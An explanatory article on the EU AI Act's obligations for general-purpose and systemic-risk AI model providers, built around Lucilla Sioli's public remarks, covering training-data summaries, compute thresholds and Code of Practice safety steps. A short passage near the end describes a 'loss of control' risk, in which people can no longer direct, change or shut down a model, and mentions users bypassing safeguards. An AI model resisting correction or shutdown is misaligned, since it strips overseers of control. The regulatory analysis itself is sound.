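# Lucilla Sioli on the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose and systemic-risk AI models

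## Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office and the models the rules cover

The EU AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Much of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, the large models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral that other firms use to build those products. Lucilla Sioli is the director of the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises the companies providing these models.

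### Career and public statements

Sioli, an economist, has worked for the Commission since 1997. She holds doctorates from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, according to *Lucilla SIOLI*, a biography from IHI, the EU health-research partnership on whose board she sits. Before the AI Office existed, she was director for AI and digital industry in DG Connect, the Commission's digital policy department. In that post she led the work on the AI Act under Commissioner Thierry Breton, Berlucchi wrote in *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence*. The Commission announced on 29 May 2024 that she would head the new office, Kroet reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*. The change took effect on 16 June. She still held the title at a parliamentary hearing on 14 July 2026, which White covered in *MEPs question Anthropic's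 EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

Her public statements on the model rules are few, and the records of them vary a good deal:

- 2024, Università Cattolica, Milan: a public event on the AI Act, while she still held her earlier post. Berlucchi's article for the university quotes her at some length, mostly on AI systems.
- 2024, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML): an invited talk, with an abstract, Sioli's *View of AI from the European Commission* (2024).
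- 12 May 2025: a remark that the Code of Practice, the voluntary rulebook for model providers, would appear in July, ten weeks or so behind schedule. Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, reported it.
- 19 July 2025, an ICML workshop on technical AI governance: a 25-minute talk on exactly this subject, again with only an abstract, Sioli's *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*. It lists the office's projects, among them a network of outside evaluators and a scientific panel to advise on enforcement.
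- 28 August 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank: an interview with Laura Caroli, with a full transcript, CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025).
- 6 May 2026, the European Parliament's internal market committee: press reports with short quotations, chiefly LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* and Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.
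- 14 July 2026, the same committee: White's report, with two quotations, neither of them about the duties themselves.

According to Table.Media's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), Sioli was also on a panel in San Francisco in November 2024 and at a Berlin conference the following autumn, where she spoke about how to get European industry to use AI.

These remarks cover a small part of the subject. At CSIS, Sioli discussed the model rules in a handful of answers. She said that providers have transparency obligations, that the most advanced models carry more, that a Code exists to help, and when the rules apply. She did not explain how to tell whether a model is general-purpose, or what a provider has to document. The 2026 hearings were largely about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws had alarmed lawmakers, and what her office could do about models like it. The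 rest is in the Act and the Commission's documents, and what appears only there should not be attributed to her.

### One office, two jobs

At CSIS, Sioli said the AI Office both promotes European AI and puts the AI Act into effect. To promote AI, her staff write strategy, fund research and support "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that universities and start-ups can use for free. She said "at least three, four units out of six" work on innovation. The European Commission's page on the office lists units for excellence in AI and robotics, regulation and compliance, and AI safety. In June 2026, about 40 of the office's roughly 140 staff worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

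So one director is responsible both for building up an industry and for policing part of it. Officials who want companies to invest in Europe have a reason to go easy on them, but Sioli sees no conflict. She told Caroli that businesses and citizens will use AI only if they trust it, so her office treats "the innovation policy and the trust policy as two sides of the same coin". That explains why the Commission wants both policies, but not quite why the same people should run them.

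### Models, systems and providers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be used in many different systems. Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it, and a recruitment firm uses it to build a program that reads applications and ranks candidates. The language model is the general-purpose model, and the ranking program built on it is an AI system. The two companies have different duties under the Act. The recruitment firm's are heavy because the Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. In Milan, Sioli gave hiring as an example of high risk.

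The split also decides who supervises whom. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the arrangement a hybrid, in which the member states and the Commission share the work. The AI Office supervises the model's provider, and a national authority ordinarily supervises the recruitment firm. The European Parliament's summary of the 2026 amendments describes a change under which the AI Office would generally supervise both the model and the ranking program if the same company or corporate group had made them. Exceptions include sectors that have their own supervisors.

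It is harder to say where general-purpose models end and narrower ones begin, because the definition depends on "generality", which can't be measured directly. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore offer an indicative test, which its questions and answers on the guidelines explain. Under this test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission equates 10^23 FLOP with the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large dataset. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, only above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold a hundred times higher.

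The Commission accepts that the test will sometimes misclassify models. For example, a model that only transcribes speech could exceed 10^23 FLOP and still not be general enough to qualify. A smaller model below that threshold could qualify if it handles many kinds of task competently.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Companies outside the EU are also providers if they do this. At CSIS, Sioli first spoke of obligations for providers, but then mistakenly described the Code of Practice as showing how "deployers" of models can meet them. Under the Act, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system professionally, such as an employer who runs the ranking program, and the Code is not addressed to deployers.

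"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. This can be through a download, a cloud service, an app with the model inside it, or an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Under the guidelines, a provider's internal use of its model can also count, so the duties can apply even if it never sells the model, where that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

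### Which texts bind, and from when

The Act is the only law among the texts that model providers work with, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it with authority. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act. The Commission states that they are not binding, but it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider who reads the Act differently should expect to defend that reading.

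The Code of Practice, written by independent experts, is voluntary. Providers may follow it to show that they comply, or show this another way. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*, though Sioli remembered it at CSIS as the end of July. The Act does, however, require providers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, using the AI Office's template.

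The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had powers to enforce the duties, including by fines, since 2 August 2026. Sioli gave the same start date at CSIS and put the deadline for older models in "the summer of 2027". She gave the same date for the enforcement powers at the hearing in May 2026.

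Reports of a "delay to the AI Act" concern its rules for high-risk systems, not those for general-purpose models. When Caroli asked about such rumours, Sioli said that companies wanted the high-risk rules postponed because the technical standards they would need were running late. The Commission was still assessing this, she said, and only Parliament and Council could change a date written into the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, has since postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that certain other EU laws cover. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which gives these dates, also confirms that the start of enforcement against model providers did not change. The recruitment firm in the example therefore has until December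 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, but the company behind its language model can already be fined if it released the model after 2 August 2025.

### Sioli's case for the rules, and the objection to it

At CSIS, Caroli asked Sioli whether regulation holds Europe back, and later raised the American view of Europe as a continent of fear and overregulation. Sioli replied that there is "no tradeoff between innovation and regulation", reasoning that rules create trust and trust brings users. This argument about demand may well hold for a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool. It applies much less to a company deciding where to train a model or whether to release it in Europe, which are the decisions the model duties affect.

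She had been less categorical in Milan the year before, when she said that drafting the Act was "very complicated" because of "tensions between the defense of our rights" and access to innovative technology. The two statements are compatible if the drafters faced a real tension and resolved it by matching the rules to the risk. But the earlier statement is more believable, because in it she admitted that there was something to balance.

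Her second argument is that without the AI Act, there might have been 27 national laws, one for each member state. This is a good argument for a European law over national ones if the member states would have legislated, but it does not show that a European law is better than no law at all. The argument is strongest for general-purpose models, because their providers deal with one supervisor in Brussels, while the makers of AI systems still mostly face national authorities.

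Sioli blamed fragmented markets "more than anything else" for Europe's lag. Capital markets and employment still differ from one member state to the next, so young companies struggle to grow across the continent, and the biggest digital platforms developed in the United States. Those platforms brought the cloud computing and large stores of data that a company needs to train a model. She added that Europe has no cluster of firms as dense as Silicon Valley's. The timing supports her explanation, since the American lead in platforms is much older than the AI Act, and the Act's duties on models had applied for less than a month when she spoke.

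At the Milan event Daniele Bellasio, deputy editor of the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, warned that Europe's lead in protecting rights could push investment towards "less regulated markets", including China and the United States. In July 2025 nearly 50 of Europe's largest companies asked for a two-year pause, and their chief executives argued that the EU's complex rules put its ambitions in AI at risk, Dawn (2025) reported. Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz were among them. None of those four is known for training general-purpose models, so their appeal is better evidence of the burden on firms that use AI or build it into products than of the burden on model providers. Both warnings are predictions, and neither includes a figure for investment that has gone elsewhere.

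Sioli's counter-evidence is no better. She pointed more than once to a call for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models, which drew more than 76 expressions of interest. She took this to show that investors understand the AI Act and are still willing to invest. But public money will pay for part of each centre, expressions of interest are not binding, and the call closed in June 2025, before the model duties applied. By her own description, many of the bidders were energy companies, telecoms companies and others that would not be providers of a model.

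She also told Caroli that "90 percent of the artificial intelligence market is not regulated". The figure has been widely repeated out of context. She introduced it with "I would say" and gave no source. She was talking about uses of AI, because the Act applies its rules to a list of risky uses and leaves most others alone. Even for uses, the figure depends on what counts as regulated. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, and this rule covers a great many products that are not high-risk.

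The figure is not relevant to model providers, because their duties do not depend on what anyone does with the model. If nine in ten of the products built on a language model were spelling checkers and travel planners that the Act barely regulates, the company that trained it would still have every duty that applies to a general-purpose model. Sioli said in the same answer that in proposing the Act the Commission had in mind "regulating the use of a technology". That was true of the 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter entered the law later, during the negotiations with Parliament and Council.

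## Duties of every provider: documentation, copyright policy and the training-data summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market.

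### What the AI Office and other companies receive

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it, and the data, computing power and energy used. The provider must keep the documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use, but hands it over only when the AI Office asks. A national authority that needs information from it must request it through the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

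Providers must supply the information for other companies without waiting for a request. In the earlier example, the language model's provider should give it to the recruitment firm that builds a ranking program on the model. The information covers the tasks the model is meant for, the uses the provider allows, the format of inputs and outputs, the tools needed to build the model into a product, and the type and origin of the training data. The firm could hardly meet its own duties under the Act without knowing the model's limits. The Act does not require the provider to publish either set of documents.

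### The copyright policy

Training a model involves copying many works, which normally requires the rightsholders' permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner". For content on the open web, that means a signal that software can read. A provider that wants to mine a reserved work needs authorisation, usually through a licence.

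The best-known signal is robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists which pages particular crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) should not visit. It works for a newspaper that controls its own site but does little for a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites. The European Commission concedes that existing methods have limitations. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes a study of a central registry that would identify works by their digital fingerprints. Parliament had asked for a few standard formats and proposed that the EU's Intellectual Property Office manage the list of exclusions.

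Article 53 requires the provider to have a policy to identify and comply with these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology. In practice, its crawler has to check each page for a signal before copying it, and leave the page out of the training data if it finds one. The provider also has to consider datasets that others compiled, because their crawlers may have ignored the same signals.

Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice commit to using crawlers that obey robots.txt and any later version that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, shows to be workable. They also commit to respecting other machine-readable signals that standards bodies adopt or that an EU-level process identifies. The European Commission was still running that process when it answered Parliament. Signatories must not bypass paywalls, and must keep their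 crawlers off sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. They agree to reduce the risk that products built on their models reproduce protected works, and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints.

All of this assumes that the text-and-data-mining exception covers the training of such models, which the Court of Justice has not yet decided. In a pending case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of the publisher's news articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court on 3 November that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on those articles. The opinion still discusses training and leans towards applying the exception to it. It does not bind the Court, which may well leave the question undecided.

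### What the template asks for

The fourth duty, to publish a summary of the training content, is the only one whose result the public can read. The provider must publish the summary on its own website and wherever it distributes the model, by the time it places the model on the EU market. If it trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and the rules for completing it.

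The summary covers every stage of training, but it need not cover material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless it is also used to train the model. The part of the Hungarian case that Szpunar considered relevant is about this kind of lookup, so even a very good summary would be of little use to the publisher in that case.

In the first part of the template, general information, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the release date. It also lists the languages in the data and reports the amount of each type of data in one of three very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

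The second part, on data sources, has six headings:

- Public datasets: the provider names each "large" one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- Private datasets: for data licensed from rightsholders, the provider states only that it has licences and for what type of content. It names other private datasets only if they are already publicly known.
- Crawled data: the provider names its crawlers, gives the period of collection and describes the sites. It then lists the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
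- User data: the provider states whether it trained on people's use of its products, and which products.
- Synthetic data: it names the models on the market whose output it used for training, and describes any others.
- Other sources, such as books that the provider scanned itself.

The third part, on data processing, covers how the provider respected rights reservations and what it did to remove illegal content.

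Suppose an invented company, Alder, crawls 2 million domains to train a language model. One of them belongs to a regional newspaper. Part of its summary might look like this:

| Field | Alder's entry | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | The exact amount and the share from each source |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | Which pages Alder kept |
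| Licensed data | Yes, text | Which publishers, which works and at what price |
| Crawled data | AlderBot, March 2024 to May 2026, with a list of 200,000 domains that includes the newspaper's | Which articles, and how many |
| Rights reservations | AlderBot obeys robots.txt | Whether it did so on any particular site |

The newspaper learns that Alder trained on content from its site. If its robots.txt file blocked AlderBot for the whole period, the newspaper has good grounds for a complaint. But the list omits 1.8 million other domains, whose owners learn nothing from it. If Alder were a small firm, it would have to list only 1,000 domains. The newspaper's domain would also be missing if its articles had reached Alder only through Common Crawl, because the template treats that as a public dataset and does not require providers to list the domains inside it. The European Commission recommends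 that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but providers may refuse.

### Sioli's remark on copyright, and the dispute over detail

At CSIS, Sioli raised copyright in an answer about China's plan for global AI governance. She said that being responsible means more than ensuring a model is safe in terms of "biological or nuclear impacts". It also concerns how companies handle personal data, and "copyright rules should be respected" when they train models on it. She wanted international discussions to include these subjects, although she understood that this might be uncomfortable for "certain parts of the world". She did not mention the template, which the Commission had published five weeks earlier.

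Article 53 requires a copyright policy, but the duty to protect personal data comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation, which national authorities enforce. The training-data summary may help people use their data protection rights, since it shows whether a provider trained on its users' data. The AI Office can check that a provider has a copyright policy and has completed the summary template correctly, but it does not check work by work what went into a model. Rightsholders who think a provider broke the rules mostly have to pursue the matter themselves, and they need evidence to do so.

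In March 2025, major copyright holders said that a draft of the Code offered "no meaningful assistance" in enforcing their rights, Fortune (2025) reported. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template for the training-data summary, makes a similar criticism of the summary in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It had wanted precise figures for the size and make-up of datasets, but the AI Office "settled for broad, approximate ranges".

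Providers cite trade secrets as a reason to limit disclosure. Training data is one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets", according to Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024), and a full account of it would help competitors copy a model. Under the Act, the AI Office must take trade secrets into account. The European Commission did so by varying the detail required for each data source. It asked for the least detail about licensed data, because those rightsholders already know about the deal. Open Future (2024) had argued that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for disclosing nothing.

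Providers have a good case for keeping the exact mix of their training data secret, and the template allows this. They have a much weaker case for withholding the names of the websites they crawl, since competitors crawl much the same public web.

### What providers have published

For months the largest providers published almost no training-data summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reports that in December 2025 there was no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models, all released after the duty began to apply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider.

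In March 2026, an unnamed AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including through the training-data summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The large providers published their summaries when enforcement was close. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. On 7 August, researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December they had found 80, according to their online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. They also list 46 models that they think need a summary and lack one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. That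 list is preliminary because one summary can sometimes cover several models.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the summary covering Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. Pleias, a small developer, got an A+ for both on one of its summaries, so the template can be completed well. The grades are the lab's own and have no legal force.

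More seriously, as of August, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Where the template calls for a list of domain names, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It gives the period of crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI was founded in 2015. When asked whether it has licences from rightsholders, OpenAI ticks "other", a box that is not in the template, instead of "yes" or "no". According to the blogger Maynard, Google's summary answers only three of the six questions about sources.

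The hypothetical newspaper could not tell from OpenAI's entry whether its site was among the sources. The template plainly asks for the names, and a description of categories is hard to accept as a substitute. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported some early uncertainty about how far the 10% rule reaches, but that might explain a list of the wrong length better than it explains a missing list.

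In late August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions.

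### The exemption for open-source models

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the two sets of documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary because, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data or how the provider complied with copyright law.

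The conditions are strict, and many models that people call "open" would not meet them. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Licences that allow only research, or that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users, do not qualify. The provider may require users to credit it and may add proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. The provider must also publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on how to use it.

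To qualify for the open-source exemption, the provider also can't charge for the model. The Commission counts some indirect payments as charging, such as paid advertisements on the provider's own site if the model is available only there. The provider can still sell optional support. Systemic-risk models get no exemption, however open they are.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

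Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The European Commission considers such a company a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^22 FLOP, one six-hundredth of the original compute, does not meet the criterion, but a company that retrains it with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, half the original compute, does.

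If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

If the model in the example is not a systemic-risk model, both companies get the same result under the fallback. But the fallback limit is 60 times lower, so a company that used 10^23 FLOP would count as a provider only if it did not know the original figure. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for that figure.

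Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, since a small amount of well-chosen training can alter its behaviour considerably. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the criterion now, and expects that more will as companies use more compute to modify models.

A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for what it changed. The company that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP would document its own training run, apply a copyright policy to the data it added, and publish a summary of that data, naming the original model. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the company also takes on the added duties for such models.

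## Systemic risk: the compute threshold, designation and the added duties

The AI Act adds safety duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. At CSIS, Sioli called this class "the most advanced models". She did not mention training compute, which in practice is the main criterion for deciding which models belong to it.

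### How the Act defines the class

Her phrase is close to the legal definition. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the model either reaches many people or could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through products other companies build on the model.

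This makes the class relative. As the best models improve, a model must be more capable to fall into it, and the European Commission confirms that it has no fixed level of capability in mind. That is an odd way to define a danger, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out. But the relative definition does keep the heaviest duties on a fairly small number of companies.

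A model can be classed as posing systemic risk in two ways. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the Commission's general questions and answers on the Act, the provider of a model below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission or meet the safety duties unless the model is designated.

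### Estimating the compute

For many large language models, a provider can estimate training compute with a formula from the guidelines:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two when the model makes a prediction and four when training corrects it.

Suppose Alder, the invented company, plans to train two models on 15 trillion tokens each. The larger has 400 billion parameters, so it needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The smaller has 70 billion parameters and needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

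Alder could check the larger figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, run at half that speed for 42 days, they also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The formula is meant for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model had 600 billion parameters but used 40 billion for each token, putting the full 600 billion into the formula would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the training would take about 3.6 × 10^24. The threshold applies to the operations performed, so this model would be below it.

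Besides the main training run, the European Commission requires providers to count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. They must also count the compute used to generate text that they then discard.

Generating synthetic training data could push Alder's smaller model over the threshold. Suppose the larger model writes 5 trillion tokens of text for it, and Alder keeps only the best trillion as part of the 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Alder's estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in its own best judgement, so an honest estimate could fall on either side of the threshold.

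Alder does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model, even though the smaller one learned from its output. Alder can also leave out the compute used for safety testing and failed experiments that only informed its researchers.

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, whatever the versions are called. Later training therefore adds to the model's total compute, and a model can pass the threshold after its release. This reading also extends the transition period for older models to their newer versions. A version released in late 2026 may have until August 2027 to comply if it comes from the same run as a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a version qualifies, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

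### From notification to decision

For Alder's larger model, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Alder estimates the total compute before the main training run. It has to reserve chips well in advance, so it can know the figure by then.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, Alder notifies the Commission within two weeks. It gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it reached it. For a model with an estimate below the threshold, it would keep tracking compute and notify the Commission if that changed.
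3. With the notification, Alder may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts that place the model well behind the leaders.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and gives reasons. Before a rejection, Alder can see a draft of the decision and respond.
5. If the Commission accepts the argument, the added duties end when it informs Alder. Alder must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

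Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. The Commission interprets them as starting when the model meets the threshold. Alder's model would do so about 12 days into its 42-day training run.

Good safeguards do not qualify a model for exemption. If Alder argued that its model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, the Commission would answer that the risk exists and that Alder is mitigating it, as the Act requires. This is sensible because users can sometimes bypass safeguards, and thieves can remove them from a stolen model.

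### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data and compute, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A fairly ordinary model could therefore qualify because many companies depend on it.

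The provider of a designated model must meet the added duties from the moment it learns of the decision. After six months it can ask the Commission to reassess, but only if it gives new and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model that met the threshold if the provider failed to notify the Commission. In that case the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, and the provider risks a fine.

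Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's announcement of 30 July 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, mentions neither a list nor any designation. The AI Office evidently has its own working list. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their added duties when the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. A public list would let companies that build on these models see which of their suppliers have those duties.

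### Is compute the right measure?

The main advantage of compute is that a provider can estimate it before the model exists. Capability tests come later, when the provider has already spent the money to build the model and wants to release it. Compute is also much simpler to calculate than a score for general ability, which experts would disagree about.

The compute threshold can misclassify models in both directions. According to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in spring 2025 that large numbers of models were probably already above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

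The counting rules add to the second problem. A small model can learn much from a large one's answers, yet the large model's training compute does not count towards the small one's total. A provider can also make a model more capable after training, without adding to its training compute, by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Designation can deal with such cases, but only after the AI Office has noticed them.

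France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, although the Act already lets providers contest the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to simplify digital rules.

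Raising the threshold would solve only one of the two problems. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover Alder's larger model, which would be reasonable if that model were well behind the leaders. But the model that uses 40 billion of its 600 billion parameters would still fall outside the presumption, however capable it was. To cover it automatically, the Commission would need to add a test of capability, which it may do by the same kind of delegated act.

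Progress on both has been slow. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, even though tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The July announcement mentions no change either.

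Under *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. There is a strong case that an amendment is necessary now. A centre with 100,000 of the chips in the Alder example would perform 10^25 operations in less than three days. Almost any large training run in one of the gigafactories that Sioli's office is promoting would exceed the threshold.

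### The four added duties

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay
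- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity duty covers attacks on the model, such as theft of its weights. Attacks that people carry out with the model's help come under risk assessment and mitigation.

In public statements, it is easy to confuse a model's protection against theft with its usefulness to hackers. At the May 2026 hearing, Despina Spanou, a deputy director-general in the Commission department that contains the AI Office, said that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act would together ensure a high level of cybersecurity for "all AI systems with systemic risks", according to Agence Europe. The Act's systemic-risk category consists of models rather than systems, and a model that is very well protected against theft can still be useful to hackers.

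Sioli's own remarks are mostly about evaluation. At CSIS she said it was "important to be able to evaluate these models" and described joint tests with other countries' AI safety institutes, for example of how a model behaves in different languages. These tests are cooperation between public bodies and do not replace those the Act requires of providers.

### How the Code turns the duties into steps

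The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. A company that follows it first writes a framework describing how it will assess and manage risk, and must have this ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission. For each model, it then examines at least four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps someone cause an attack or accident with such materials
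- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation: the model is used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of important decision-makers.

It must look for other systemic risks as well, including threats to fundamental rights.

For cyber offence, Alder might decide in advance not to release a model that lets an amateur break into a well-defended hospital network, unless safeguards reliably prevent this. It tests the model on practice networks, with the tools real attackers would have, and tries to get round its own safeguards. If the model comes too close to the limit, Alder can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor its use or restrict access to vetted customers. Then it tests again. If the risk is still unacceptable by its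 own criteria, the Code commits Alder not to release the model.

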